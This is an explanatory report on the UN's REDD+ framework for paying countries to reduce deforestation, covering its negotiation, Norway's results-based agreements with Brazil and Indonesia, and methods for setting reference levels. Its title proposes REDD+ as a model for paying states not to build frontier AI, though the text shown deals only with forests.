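# REDD+ payments for avoided deforestation as a model for paying states not to build frontier AI

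## What REDD+ is and how it was negotiated

REDD+ is the United Nations framework for rewarding developing countries that reduce emissions from deforestation and forest degradation, or that conserve and enhance the carbon in their forests. Governments negotiated it between 2005 and 2015 under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty to which nearly all states belong. Its main instrument is the results-based payment, in which a rich country, a fund or a company pays a forest country after a result has been measured, rather than in advance for planned activities.

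Forests matter to the climate because trees store carbon, and clearing and burning them releases much of it as carbon dioxide, though the amount is uncertain. *Should we include avoidance of deforestation in the international response* (Schlamadinger, Ciccarese and colleagues, 2005) cited an estimate that changes in land use released 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon a year in the 1990s, about a quarter of global emissions, with a margin of error of 0.8 billion tonnes either way. *Generating Carbon Finance through avoided deforestation* (Ebeling and Yasue, 2008) attributed up to a fifth of carbon dioxide emissions to tropical deforestation. *Fundo Amazônia Documento do Projeto* (2013), from Brazil's state development bank, BNDES, attributed about a tenth of all greenhouse gas emissions to deforestation in developing countries.

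Landholders clear forest mostly because crops and cattle earn them more than standing trees do. BNDES reports that pasture covered about 62% of the cleared land in the Brazilian Amazon in 2008. Keeping carbon in the trees benefits everyone on Earth, but it earns nothing for the landholder or for the government that could stop the clearing. REDD+ is an attempt to pay governments for preventing that clearing.

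### The payment

The two sides start from a reference level, which is the amount of deforestation or emissions against which they measure a result (in single projects people call it a baseline). At the end of the period the country measures what it actually emitted, and then:

payment = price per tonne × (reference level − measured emissions)

If the reference level is 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the country emits 80 million, and the price is $5 a tonne, the payment is $100 million. If the country emits 100 million tonnes or more, it receives nothing. The parties negotiate the price, and the reference level is usually a proxy for what emissions would have been without the payment, which nobody can observe.

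Additionality means that a result would not have occurred without the payment. If a slump in beef prices would have brought emissions down to 80 million tonnes anyway, the $100 million bought nothing. Leakage occurs when restraining deforestation in one place moves it to another. A rancher whom the police keep out of one valley may clear the next. Reversal is the later loss of forest carbon that a payer has already paid to protect, and permanence is the absence of reversal. A fire, or clearing under a new government, can release a tonne of carbon ten years after the payer counted it as saved. Monitoring means measuring how much forest was lost and how much carbon it held. Countries use satellite images for the area and measurements on the ground for the carbon.

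The same formula can cover a whole country or one patch of forest. A jurisdictional programme counts results across a country, state or province. A single-site project counts them within one reserve or concession, and its developer usually sells the credits to companies under the rules of a private standards body such as Verra. *Error log* (Carbon Market Watch, 2023) examines Verra's four most popular methods for forest projects. Scale makes a large difference to leakage. If clearing shifts from a project into the neighbouring district, the developer can still report success, while a national count would show no reduction. The UN framework counts by country, so much of the criticism of "REDD+ credits" concerns projects that developed alongside it.

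### Why Kyoto left standing forest out

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped the emissions of industrialised countries. Its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let them meet part of their caps by paying for emission cuts in developing countries, which had no caps. Each credit they bought was an offset, which let the buyer emit a tonne more at home because somebody abroad had emitted a tonne less. In Bonn in July 2001, governments agreed that planting trees could earn offsets in the Protocol's first period, 2008 to 2012, but avoiding deforestation could not.

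Fearnside (2001), in *Environmentalists split over Kyoto and Amazonian deforestation*, reported that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and most Latin American governments favoured credits for avoided deforestation, and that European governments opposed them. Environmental groups split along similar geographic lines. Greenpeace International and WWF International opposed the credits, while The Nature Conservancy and Environmental Defense, both headquartered in the United States, supported them. Brazil accepted credits for plantations but refused them for avoided deforestation, which Fearnside attributed to its foreign ministry's fear of the "internationalization" of the Amazon. Fearnside, an ecologist at a Brazilian research institute in the Amazon, supported the credits, so his account of European motives (a wish to raise American fuel prices and resentment of American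 consumption) is an opponent's guess and should be treated with some caution.

Schlamadinger and colleagues list the stated objections as leakage, non-permanence, uncertainty about how much deforestation a project had really avoided, and scale. The objection about scale was that forests might supply so many credits that industrialised countries would put less effort into burning less coal and oil. At the rates of the time, deforestation in Brazil and Indonesia was on course to produce emissions equal to four fifths of what the whole Kyoto Protocol would save in its first commitment period.

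Scale and sovereignty probably counted for more than permanence did. Planted trees can burn too, and in December 2003 governments dealt with that risk by making plantation credits expire, so that the buyer has to replace the carbon if the trees disappear. They had also limited a buyer's use of such credits to 1% of its base-year emissions per year. Similar rules could have covered standing forest. Another option, suggested by Fearnside, was to grant less than one tonne of credit for each tonne kept in the forest, since even a temporary delay in warming has some value.

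At the same 2003 conference, a group around Santilli proposed compensated reduction, a scheme that would measure deforestation by country instead of by project. A government would volunteer a target for deforestation across its whole territory. For Brazil, the baseline would be average emissions in the 1980s. If a country's emissions fell below its baseline, it could sell the difference to industrialised countries at the end of the period, and would then have a continuing duty not to let deforestation rise again. A national count includes clearing that moves from one part of the country to another, and the continuing duty addresses the risk that later clearing will undo the reduction.

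Schlamadinger and colleagues largely accepted this, with reservations that have aged well. The host country would have to carry full liability for its forest carbon, in later periods as well as the current one. Many countries had poor national data. The climate would gain from forest credits only if the industrialised countries tightened their caps to make room for them. And a government needs money at the start of a programme, whereas the scheme paid at the end. (Their suggested fix was to sell options on future credits.)

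### A market or a fund

Papua New Guinea took the national approach into the formal negotiations. On 28 July 2005 its government asked for a new agenda item at the coming conference in Montreal, and it then filed a joint submission with Costa Rica, UNFCCC's *Reducing emissions from deforestation in developing countries* (2005). Costa Rica and seven other states, including Bolivia, Chile and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, wrote in support. The two governments complained that standing forests brought in no money, so poor countries and the people living in them had "little incentive to prevent deforestation", a passage that *The Context of REDD+ in Papua New Guinea* reproduces. The Los Angeles Times' *Rain Forest Nations Seek Incentive to Conserve* summarized the offer as "Pay us, and we will preserve our rain forests."

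Prime Minister Michael Somare wanted industrial nations to pay. In remarks published by IATP, an American institute for farm and trade policy, he spoke of them "offering markets for carbon off-sets and forest products". Governments did not agree to this in Montreal. Under UNFCCC's draft conclusions of the same title (2005), they took note of the submission and invited further views, and the subject stayed on the agenda.

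Brazil answered in Nairobi in November 2006 with a plan that contained no offsets at all, and UNFCCC (2007) printed the worked-out version a few months later. Industrialised countries would pay voluntarily, with new money, and could not use the results to meet their Kyoto caps, so that every tonne saved in a forest would come on top of cuts at home. Forest countries would also join voluntarily and take on no future targets. Brazil specified the sum in some detail:

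- The reference rate rests on the previous ten years of deforestation, from at least four non-consecutive years of data, and takes the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. That is a cautious choice, since it makes the rate harder to beat.
- Every three years the country recalculates the rate from its latest results, but the new figure applies only if it is lower than the old one.
- A bad year becomes a debit. A country that overshoots by 10 million tonnes and then undershoots by 25 million receives payment for 15 million.

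Brazil refused to count reductions against a projected rise in deforestation, which it called "virtual". It also excluded payment for simply maintaining forest. Both choices suited Brazil, which had cleared 27,772 square kilometres of the Amazon in 2004, its second-highest annual figure up to then, and had since brought the rate down. They offered almost nothing to countries that had never cleared much forest.

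Seventeen countries, including Papua New Guinea and Costa Rica, submitted a competing plan in the same round. They wanted a mechanism that could use a market, a fund or both, with looser carbon accounting and a lower price per tonne on the fund side. Their reference scenario started from past emissions but added a "development adjustment" for national circumstances, which allows the kind of upward correction that is not possible under Brazil's ratchet. They also proposed a stabilisation fund for countries with very low deforestation, so that clearing would not move there, and an enabling fund to pay for preparation. Citing the British government's Stern Review, they estimated that halving deforestation within a decade would take $5 billion to $10 billion a year. They made deeper caps in rich countries a precondition, because otherwise the volume of forest credits would lower the price of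 other credits.

Colombia wanted a more market-based approach and asked for avoided deforestation to be included in the CDM itself. It argued that voluntary aid would never supply a steady enough flow of money, which is the main argument against Brazil's design. The argument for Brazil's design is the same one European governments had made in 2001. An offset moves emissions from one place to another, so a payment lowers the total only if it creates no offset or if the caps are lowered too.

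### From Bali to Paris

At Bali in December 2007, governments did not decide whether a market or a fund would finance REDD+, but they agreed to encourage voluntary pilot activities. The text, in UNFCCC's *Decision booklet REDD+* (2016), covers forest degradation as well as deforestation. On scale, it favoured those who wanted national accounting. A pilot could cover part of a country, but its sponsors had to check for displaced emissions, and subnational work was to be a step towards national accounting. On the reference level, the text combined the two camps' positions by saying that reductions should be based on historical emissions, "taking into account national circumstances".

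Brazil created the Amazon Fund by decree on 1 August 2008, before the REDD+ negotiations had finished. The fund takes donations, much as Brazil had proposed in Nairobi, and Norway became its main donor.

Before the Copenhagen conference of December 2009, Papua New Guinea (2009) circulated a draft article that would have set up a REDD+ mechanism, drawing on joint submissions from 29 countries. The conference was meant to produce a new climate treaty but did not. In the Copenhagen Accord, a political statement that the conference noted but did not adopt, heads of government called for the immediate creation of a REDD+ mechanism. The formal decision was narrower and dealt mostly with monitoring, where the dispute was over who could do the checking. Forest countries would build and run their own national systems, combining satellite data with inventories on the ground, and would make the results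 "available and suitable for review" by outsiders. Governments put off deciding who would review the results and how strictly.

Governments agreed on most of REDD+'s structure at Cancún a year later. They defined five eligible activities: reducing deforestation, reducing degradation, conserving forest carbon, managing forests sustainably, and enhancing forest carbon. They also agreed that countries would proceed in phases, first developing strategies and building capacity, then implementing policies and running pilots, and finally moving to fully measured results. This partly addressed the complaint that payment for results doesn't help a government that lacks the money to start, because donors could support the early phases before there were any results.

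The Cancún safeguards are seven conditions on how countries carry out REDD+. They include respect for the knowledge and rights of indigenous peoples, full participation of local communities, a ban on using REDD+ to convert natural forest, and actions against reversal and displacement. Because of concerns about sovereignty, the text provides for no outside inspection, and each country reports through its own system on how it is "addressing and respecting" the safeguards. Negotiators accepted subnational reference levels only as an interim measure.

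Governments returned to the question of finance in Durban in 2011 and settled it by ruling nothing out. Finance could come from public or private, bilateral or multilateral sources, and "appropriate market-based approaches could be developed", as could non-market ones. Neither Brazil nor the rainforest coalition lost outright, but the decision did not give them a funded UN instrument.

In Warsaw in November 2013, governments adopted seven decisions known as the Warsaw Framework for REDD+, which set out the review process that Copenhagen had left undefined. A country seeking payment can have two forest experts, one from a developing and one from a developed country, join the team that analyses its reported results. The experts may ask for clarification, and the country answers "to the extent possible". A separate technical assessment covers the reference level, but its assessors may not judge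 the country's domestic policies. Payers thus got an international check on the calculations, but the reviewers cannot enter a forest country uninvited. Stricter verification may apply if the UN ever sets up a market for the results.

The Warsaw decisions also gave the Green Climate Fund, the UN's main climate fund, "a key role" in paying, and created a public information hub for results and payments. According to Third World Network, Brazil said in its closing statement that the international architecture was now complete.

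The Paris conference of December 2015 added three small decisions, one of which confirms that a country need not document benefits other than carbon to qualify for payment. Article 5 of the Paris Agreement encourages governments to implement and support the existing framework, including results-based payments, but does not oblige anyone to pay. It creates no new mechanisms, and the technical assessments and reporting of results continue under the Agreement, according to the UNFCCC's REDD+ site. Trading between countries is covered separately in Article 6, and the dispute over it, the oldest in the subject, remained unresolved after the negotiations.

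### What a country needs before anyone pays it

Under the finished rules, a country must have a national strategy or action plan, a reference level, a forest monitoring system, and a system for reporting on safeguards. It submits the reference level for technical assessment and publishes an up-to-date summary on the safeguards. It then reports its result in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per year, using methods consistent with those behind the reference level and giving enough information for others to reconstruct the figure. Experts analyse the report, the UNFCCC secretariat publishes their findings, and the result appears on the information hub.

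A country can do all of this and still receive no payment. According to the UNFCCC's decision booklet, an entry on the hub "does not create any rights or obligations for any Party or other entity". The decisions in the booklet set no price, and they don't specify how much of a result a payer should buy, for how many years, or whether it may count the tonnes towards its own target. Governments need only promote and support actions that address the risk of reversal, which leaves open who bears the loss if a forest burns after payment. Displacement is to be monitored inside the country, and no rule charges anyone for clearing that moves across a border. The Green Climate Fund is instructed to follow the UN's methodological guidance, but other payers are only encouraged to do so. They may accept the assessed reference level or insist on a lower one, and they may hold back part of the payment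 as insurance. Norway, the World Bank and the later buyers each settled these questions in their own contracts.

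## Norway's agreements with Brazil and Indonesia

Norway signed the first of these contracts. It promised about 3 billion kroner a year (then roughly $500 million) for tropical forests at the Bali conference in December 2007. Between 2008 and 2010 it reached agreements with Tanzania, Brazil, Guyana and Indonesia, offering Brazil and Indonesia up to $1 billion each. Payments to both countries later stopped but have since resumed.

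*REDD+ as Result-based Aid* (2017), by Angelsen, an economist at the Norwegian University of Life Sciences, compares the four deals. He treats them as a form of results-based aid, in which the recipient decides how to achieve the result and an independent party verifies it. He suspects that the idea's simplicity led its supporters to overlook its problems. Erik Solheim, the Norwegian minister who did much to launch the programme, later wrote that he could not see "any large risk" in results-based payments.

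### From hectares to dollars in the Amazon

*Relatório de Atividades 2025*, the Amazon Fund's latest annual report from Brazil's state development bank, BNDES, describes each body's role. Brazil's space institute, INPE, uses satellite images to measure how much forest is cleared each year. The environment ministry converts the hectares into tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a technical committee of experts checks its method and certifies the result. BNDES can then collect donations up to the value of the certified tonnes, and it gives the money to projects. A steering committee sets the criteria for those grants. The federal government, the Amazonian states and civil society each have a bloc of seats on it, and the blocs decide by consensus.

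The fund's original formula was:

reduced emissions = (average deforestation − this year's deforestation) × carbon per hectare

The average covers ten years, and Brazil updates it every five. For 2006 to 2010, it used the average for 1996 to 2005, a decade of heavy clearing. UN-REDD's *Amazon Fund*, a slide deck from the UN programme that helps countries prepare for REDD+, gives the forest's carbon content as 100 tonnes per hectare. A tonne of carbon makes 44/12 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so each hectare counts as 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Brazil's figure was deliberately low, since published estimates for the Amazon ranged from 130 to 320 tonnes of carbon per hectare.

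Pick-upau's *Fall in deforestation enhances the donation of resources to the Amazon Fund* (2009), an environmental group's reprint of a text from Brazil's environment ministry, has the numbers for 2008. The reference was 1.96 million hectares a year, and landholders cleared 1.29 million. At the fund's price of $5 a tonne:

- 1.96 million − 1.29 million = 0.67 million hectares
- 0.67 million hectares × 367 tonnes = about 246 million tonnes of carbon dioxide
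- 246 million tonnes × $5 = about $1.2 billion

The technical committee certified 245.7 million tonnes on 1 December 2009.

Norway gave nothing like $1.2 billion that year. UN-REDD lists a first transfer of $20.9 million in October 2009 and a second of $28.2 million in August 2010, both booked against the result for 2006. (The ministry text has Norway's contribution at $100 million by December 2009, which does not match the list. The ministry may have counted money that Norway had committed but not yet sent.)

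The $1.2 billion was the most that BNDES could accept for one year's result, and no donor had agreed to pay it. Norway's whole pledge was $1 billion over several years. The donation agreement of March 2009 tied each transfer to a written request from BNDES, based on both the certified reductions and the fund's "financial needs", so the instalments were uneven. Angelsen takes this to mean that Norway paid whichever was lower. In the first years the needs were much lower, because the fund was new, BNDES had designed its procedures for larger projects, and by December 2009 it had 38 applications at various stages of evaluation. Angelsen therefore calls the deal "receipt-based". By the end of 2014 Norway had nonetheless sent 5.45 billion kroner, close to the full $1 billion.

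This arrangement removed the incentive that results-based payment is supposed to create. Angelsen calculates that under the fund's own formula Brazil "earned" $10.4 billion between 2009 and 2013, more than ten times what Norway had promised. Keeping another 100,000 hectares of forest standing in 2010 would have added $183 million to that figure, but Brazil would have received no more money because it was already far over Norway's limit. For the same reason, it would have lost no money by clearing 100,000 hectares more. Angelsen concludes that the payment worked as a lump sum.

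Donors have never paid for all the tonnes the committee has certified. It has certified about 4.4 billion tonnes for the years since 2006, and by the end of 2025 all donors together had paid for 315 million, or 7%. Each donor gets a diploma stating its contribution in tonnes. The diploma is not transferable and confers no rights or credits, so a donor cannot use it as an offset, a restriction Brazil had wanted since Nairobi.

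### What BNDES does with the money

Public agencies, NGOs, cooperatives, universities and companies can apply to BNDES for grants for projects that help prevent, monitor or fight deforestation or that support sustainable use of the forest. Up to a fifth of the money can go to monitoring and control in the rest of Brazil or in other tropical countries. In 2025 the bank approved 22 projects worth 2.2 billion reais (about $400 million). The largest, at 826 million reais, buys armoured helicopters and drones for Ibama, the federal environmental police, and builds air bases in the forest. Others equip fire brigades or help family farmers and indigenous communities supply food for school meals.

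This arrangement is very different from paying a landholder for each hectare left standing. In an evaluation for Norway's aid agency, cited by Angelsen, Helland and Mæstad point out that the fund's income depends on a national deforestation rate that its managers do not control. The managers run ordinary conservation projects and would presumably run them the same way if Norway had given them the money unconditionally. If the formula influences anyone, it must be the politicians who decide on policing and land policy, and they were already over the limit.

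### The committees disappear

Norway and Brazil disagreed from the start about who would certify the results. Brazil resisted third-party international verification, and the 2008 memorandum between the two governments does not mention it. Norway thus agreed to pay for tonnes of avoided emissions certified by a committee created by Brazilian decree. The two governments clashed over verification again at the 2012 climate conference in Doha.

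On 11 April 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro's government issued a decree with new rules for the councils and committees of the federal administration. Both of the Amazon Fund's committees ceased to exist under the decree on 28 June. The ambassadors of Norway and Germany, the second-largest donor, met Brazil's environment minister on 3 July. A day later Ola Elvestuen, Norway's climate minister, said he saw no need to change how the fund was run and that nobody could change it without Norway's consent. He also conceded that the fund might close, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Norway continues the dialogue with Brazil about the Amazon Fund* (2019). The need for Norway's consent had little practical effect by then, because the committees were already gone.

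On 16 August the ministry announced that it would not make that year's contribution. In *Norway's contribution to the Amazon Fund for 2019* (2019) it explained that Brazil had dissolved the two committees and that Norway therefore had "no legal and technical basis" to pay. It did not cite the reports of rising deforestation that Elvestuen had said in July worried him, or the Brazilian government's dismissal of the head of the space institute earlier in August. It kept to the terms of the contract, under which BNDES could request money only against tonnes that the technical committee had certified.

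The money already in Brazil stayed there. Judging by BNDES's totals, donors had paid about 3.4 billion reais into the fund by the end of 2022, and the bank had passed on less than half. Most of the rest remained at the bank because there was no steering committee to set criteria for new grants. Older projects kept receiving money, but the yearly total fell from 183 million reais in 2020 to 53 million in 2023, adjusted for inflation.

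President Lula restored both committees by decree on 1 January 2023, the day he took office. Germany, Switzerland and the United States contributed money that year, although the technical committee did not meet again until April 2024, when it certified 29.3 million tonnes for 2018. In October 2025 it certified 41.6 million tonnes for 2024, relying on a note in which the ministry found no basis for donations for any year from 2019 to 2023.

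A strict year-by-year contract would therefore have cut Norway's payments to zero for those five years, even without the dispute over committees. But the Amazon Fund lets donors pay for results from earlier years, as Norway did when it booked its first transfers against 2006. The stock of certified but unpaid tonnes is enormous, so the formula alone could hardly have stopped the payments.

Norway's renewed payments to Brazil tracked reported deforestation more closely than certified results. In November 2024, *Norway to provide NOK 670 million to Brazil following reduction in deforestation* (2024), from the Norwegian Office of the Prime Minister, linked a new contribution of about $60 million to a 31% fall in clearing over the previous year. The committee certified that year's result eleven months later.

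Japan, Denmark, Britain, Ireland and the European Union have also joined the donors since 2023. By the end of 2025 the fund had received $1.58 billion, $1.32 billion of it from Norway. The ministry has revised the formula for results from 2024 onwards. The new formula keeps the $5 price and the ten-year average, but it deducts 15% in case the forest disappears later and no longer allows the average to rise. In November 2025 the two governments agreed to discuss payments for other Brazilian ecosystems, such as the Cerrado savanna, according to the ministry's *Brazil and Norway reinforce their bilateral climate, forests and biodiversity partnership* (2025).

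### Indonesia's three phases

Indonesia signed its letter of intent with Norway on 26 May 2010. Angelsen considered it the most logical of the four contracts because it followed the sequence that UN negotiators were about to adopt, with different payment conditions in each phase.

In the first phase, Norway paid Indonesia to prepare. Indonesia was to write a national strategy, create a REDD+ agency reporting directly to the president, set up an independent institution to measure results, design a fund to receive the money and choose a pilot province. It had met these conditions by 2013, though the agency was later absorbed into a merged environment and forestry ministry.

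The second phase paid for policy changes, mainly a two-year moratorium on new concessions to convert peatland and natural forest. The moratorium began in June 2011 and covered 22.5 million hectares. Indonesia interpreted "natural forest" as primary forest, which left out an area of logged and regrowing forest about twice as large. The government also exempted food, energy and other projects it considered vital, and could do little about concessions companies already held. It has renewed the moratorium several times. Norway had paid out only 370 million kroner ($62 million) by the end of 2014, which Angelsen took as a sign of slow progress.

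In the third phase, Norway would pay for each tonne of emissions avoided. The climate ministry announced the first such payment in February 2019, nine years after the letter, in *Indonesia reports reduced deforestation, triggering first carbon payment from Norway* (2019). The payment was to cover about 4.8 million tonnes, subject to verification. By July 2020 an independent third party had verified the figures, and the tonnage had grown. *Norway will pay 530 million NOK for reduced deforestation in Indonesia* (2020) reports that emissions in the forest year 2016–17 were about 17 million tonnes below the level of the preceding decade. The two governments had agreed to deduct 35% for uncertainty, other risks and Indonesia's own contribution to the reductions. Norway would pay $5 for each of the remaining 11.2 million tonnes, or $56 million in total.

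The agreed rules left out emissions from peat, which are very large in Indonesia. Lang (2021), in *Indonesia scraps US$1 billion REDD deal with Norway*, calls this a mockery of paying for results and quotes the newsletter Development Today, which thought there might have been nothing to pay for if peat had been included. Lang's site campaigns against REDD+, but the omission matters because a country can reduce clearing and still emit more if its peat burns. The omission played no visible part in the two governments' later dispute. Both accepted the figure of 11.2 million tonnes but disagreed over the transfer.

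### Two accounts of the break

Norway said in July 2020 that it would pay once Indonesia's new Environment Fund was operating and the two countries had signed a grant agreement, which it expected that autumn. They still had no agreement on 10 September 2021, when Indonesia notified the Norwegian embassy that it was ending the letter of intent.

Lang reproduces both governments' statements from that day. Indonesia's foreign ministry blamed a "lack of concrete progress" by Norway in meeting its obligation to pay for a result that an international organisation had verified. Alue Dohong, the deputy environment minister, had told The Jakarta Post that Indonesia had not received "a single cent" from the agreement and had been wasting its time. His claim about the money is true only of payments for results, because Norway had by then spent tens of millions of dollars on the earlier phases.

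Norway replied that the two governments had been discussing a legal agreement for the transfer until the announcement. It described the talks as "constructive and progressing well" within both countries' regulatory limits. It congratulated Indonesia on its results and said it had looked forward to paying similar sums every year. Mongabay, an environmental news site, reported that the decision surprised many environmentalists.

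These accounts are compatible on the facts. Indonesia had a verified result but hadn't been paid, and Norway wanted a signed agreement before it sent any money. Angelsen explained the delay in an interview for Coca's *Why Norway's $1B agreement to protect Indonesia's forest failed* (2021). Indonesia insisted that the recipient decides how to spend money it has earned. Norway was paying out of its aid budget, so unlike a commercial buyer, it had to be able to trace the money and check that the recipient spent it well.

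In July 2026 Haruni Krisnawati, an adviser to Indonesia's forestry minister, gave a milder account, saying that the two countries had agreed to end the letter of intent because of institutional obstacles and differences of view (*Kemitraan Indonesia–Norwegia Tunjukkan Model Baru Diplomasi Iklim Berbasis Kinerja*, 2026). The statements from 2021 are better evidence, and they show that Indonesia gave notice while Norway believed it was still negotiating.

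### The new agreement and what Norway has paid since

The break lasted a year. In September 2022 the two governments signed a memorandum under which Norway would pay for "a portion" of Indonesia's verified reductions. The old measurement rules would apply to forest years up to 2019–20 and revised rules after that, according to the Norwegian government's *New bilateral partnership between Indonesia and Norway*. On 19 October they signed the missing contribution agreement with Indonesia's Environment Fund. Its 21 items cover transparency, compliance and dispute settlement, among other things. Norway agreed to send the $56 million within ten working days, the climate ministry reported in *Contribution Agreement Concluded* (2022). The tonnage and price were unchanged from Norway's 2020 announcement.

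Further payments followed:

- In December 2023 Norway announced $100 million for the forest years 2017–18 and 2018–19, according to the Norwegian Office of the Prime Minister's *Indonesia and Norway strengthen joint efforts to beat climate change* (2023). ScandAsia's *Indonesia and Norway advance forest conservation partnership* counts this as the second and third payments and matches it to 20 million tonnes.
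- In December 2024 it announced $60 million for 12 million tonnes in 2019–20, according to NICFI, Norway's forest initiative.
- On 12 November 2026, at the climate conference in Antalya, it announced a fifth contribution of $100 million, which *Indonesia & Norwegia Umumkan Kontribusi Berbasis Hasil Tahap Kelima di COP31 Antalya* reports.

The first four payments total $216 million for 43.2 million tonnes, again $5 a tonne. The fifth will bring the total to $316 million, a little under a third of the sum in the 2010 letter. Norway also agreed that week to buy up to 12 million tonnes of carbon credits from Indonesian solar plants by 2038, at $20 to $40 a tonne, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia, Norway strike carbon credit deal at COP31* (2026). That is a separate trade under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, and Norway can count the credits towards its own climate target.

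The word "portion" has affected how much Norway pays Indonesia. For 2016–17 Norway paid for every tonne that the rules made available. For 2019–20 it paid for 12 million tonnes out of a total result that NICFI puts at 237 million, or about 5%. Paying for the whole result at $5 a tonne would have cost nearly $1.2 billion before any deduction. The Indonesian deal thus now has the same flaw as the Brazilian one, in that a further million tonnes of reductions in 2019–20 would probably not have changed Norway's payment.

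Indonesia appears to have got most of what it wanted in the dispute over spending. Its government sets the priorities and manages the money through the Environment Fund, which is under the finance ministry and applies Indonesian law. Most of the money supports national programmes, and a share goes to villages, indigenous communities and youth groups as small grants, according to NICFI's *Indonesia and Norway Step Up Support for Local Climate Champions*. Norway got written terms on transparency and compliance in the agreement.

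### What each side could enforce

Angelsen expected a different kind of failure, in which the donor pays whether or not the recipient reforms its policies. He models it as a game with three stages. The two sides first agree on a sum and a set of reforms, then the recipient chooses how much to reform, and finally the donor chooses how much to pay. The donor's utility rises with both the payment and the amount of reform. The recipient's utility rises with the payment and falls with the amount of reform, since otherwise it would have reformed already.

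At the last stage, the recipient has either reformed or not, and the donor pays in full either way because it still prefers spending to not spending. The recipient foresees this, so in equilibrium it does not reform and still receives the full sum. The donor signs the contract even if it knows this in advance, because it would rather have a budget without results than no budget.

The model depends on the assumption that donors like to spend, and they have reasons to. Aid officials win promotion by disbursing money, and an agency that underspends this year risks a smaller budget next year. Norway also aims to give 1% of its national income in aid. "You simply cannot imagine how hard it is to spend money on REDD+," an official at a development agency told Angelsen in 2011. Angelsen's remedies all discourage the donor from paying for nothing: funds that carry unspent money over from year to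 year, competition between recipients, or a third party that decides on disbursement.

The game describes Norway's eagerness to sign, but it fits neither stoppage. In Brazil, Norway did refuse to pay, probably in part because of the kind of condition Brazil had broken. Whether a government has made enough progress on indigenous rights is a matter of judgement, and an official who wants to spend can usually find some progress. Whether a committee exists is a matter of fact, and because certification was a condition of payment, Norway could not pay without disregarding its own contract.

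Norway could do little more than withhold its next payment. It had claimed a veto over changes to the fund, but Brazil made the change anyway, and the earlier donations were already in a Brazilian state bank. Brazil had even less leverage over Norway, because it had no claim to the billions of dollars it had earned according to the formula. Each government could only end a yearly transfer that was small compared with the Brazilian state's budget, and Brazil went without it for more than three years.

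In Indonesia, Norway's promise to pay failed, rather than its threat to withhold payment. Angelsen lists this as a separate problem, noting that a recipient will act to earn a payment only if it believes the payment will come. He had been encouraged that the letter of intent made a UN agency responsible for disbursement. But the two governments chose a new Indonesian fund for the results payments, so nothing could be paid until the fund opened and a contract was then in place that satisfied both countries' rules. Indonesia had no way to collect the money in the meantime, so it could only wait or leave the agreement.

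Indonesia risked little money by leaving its agreement with Norway. The overdue payment was $56 million, and Indonesia's environment minister said in 2022 that the government spends over $300 million a year of its own on its forest climate plan. Bruce Mecca of the Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, told Coca that the larger risk was to Indonesia's reputation with other funders. Thirteen months after leaving, Indonesia had a contribution agreement for the same tonnes at the same price. Its exit may have hastened that agreement, or the talks may have been nearly finished anyway, as Norway maintained.

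The two deals also differed in who verified the result. An independent party had checked Indonesia's 11.2 million tonnes before the break, so the two governments did not have to renegotiate the figure when they resumed cooperation. The committee that should have certified Brazil's 2018 result no longer existed by mid-2019, and the result had no official status until a new committee met in April 2024.

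## Setting the level of deforestation to measure against

Norway paid both Brazil and Indonesia for clearing less forest than they had in earlier years. The reference level for such payments should be how much forest people would have cleared this year if nobody had offered to pay. That amount can only be guessed, even with an average of earlier years and better satellites, because both show only the clearing that happened.

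### Six methods

The simplest method is to use the historical average. Suppose a country clears 10,000 square kilometres of forest one year, then 9,000, 8,000, 7,000 and 6,000 in the next four. Its five-year average is 8,000. If it clears 6,000 again in the sixth year, it is paid for 2,000 square kilometres despite making no further progress. The parties could instead extend the trend, which gives a level of 5,000 and no payment. When clearing is rising, however, the trend gives a higher level than the average, which is why Brazil objected in 2006 to "virtual" reductions measured against a projected increase.

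Updating the average every few years keeps it closer to real conditions but weakens the incentive to reduce clearing. A country that cuts clearing lowers its own future reference level, which reduces its later payments, while one that lets clearing rise gets a higher level next time unless the rules prevent it, as the Amazon Fund's new formula does.

The reference level also depends on whether old years drop out of the average. *Resolução nº 6, de 6 de julho de 2017* (2017), from Brazil's national REDD+ commission (CONAREDD+), sets the reference for results from 2011 to 2015 at average clearing in 1996–2010, and for results from 2016 to 2020 at the average for 1996–2015. Because both periods start in 1996, the heavy clearing around the turn of the century stays in the average. The resolution's figures imply an average of about 13,889 square kilometres for 1996–2015, but only 8,141 for 2006–2015.

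Governments can also adjust an average of past deforestation for national circumstances, such as a planned road into forest that nobody could reach before. The case for adjusting is strongest for countries that have cleared little forest so far.

A model can forecast deforestation from its causes. In *Créditos de Carbono na Amazônia* (2025), the Climate Policy Initiative and the Catholic university PUC-Rio modelled the choices of landowners on more than 13,000 properties in the Brazilian Amazon. In the model, each owner decides every year to keep the forest, clear it for farming or join a carbon project, whichever pays best given crop and carbon prices, yields, transport costs and the carbon on the land. The model estimates how likely each property is to lose its forest. Nobody can make the estimate more favourable by picking a convenient region or decade, but it assumes that the owner decides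 whether to clear the land, whereas most Brazilian projects claim to prevent clearing that the owner has not planned, much of it illegal and done by outsiders.

The last method compares the protected forest with similar unprotected forest over the same years. A fall in beef prices or a change of government affects both areas, so it has little effect on the difference between them. But the seller learns its reference level only afterwards, and somebody has to find similar forest that no programme covers.

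### Brazil's result for 2026 under three averages

Brazil cleared 3,335 square kilometres of the Amazon between August 2025 and July 2026, according to INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026). That is the lowest figure since measurements began in 1988. CONAREDD+'s resolution gives two long-term averages to compare with it. A two-year average can be calculated from INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2* (2025), which reports 6,518 square kilometres for 2024 and an estimated 5,796 for 2025. The table converts area into payments at the Amazon Fund's original rates of 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare and $5 a tonne.

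| Years averaged | Reference level (km²) | Reduction in 2026 (km²) | Carbon dioxide (million tonnes) | Value at $5 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2005 | 19,632 | 16,297 | 598 | $2.99 billion |
| 1996–2015 | 13,889 | 10,554 | 387 | $1.93 billion |
| 2024–2025 | 6,157 | 2,822 | 103 | $0.52 billion |

The same forest is standing in all three rows, but the result in the top row is worth nearly six times as much as the one in the bottom row. (These are values under a formula, not sums that any donor has offered.)

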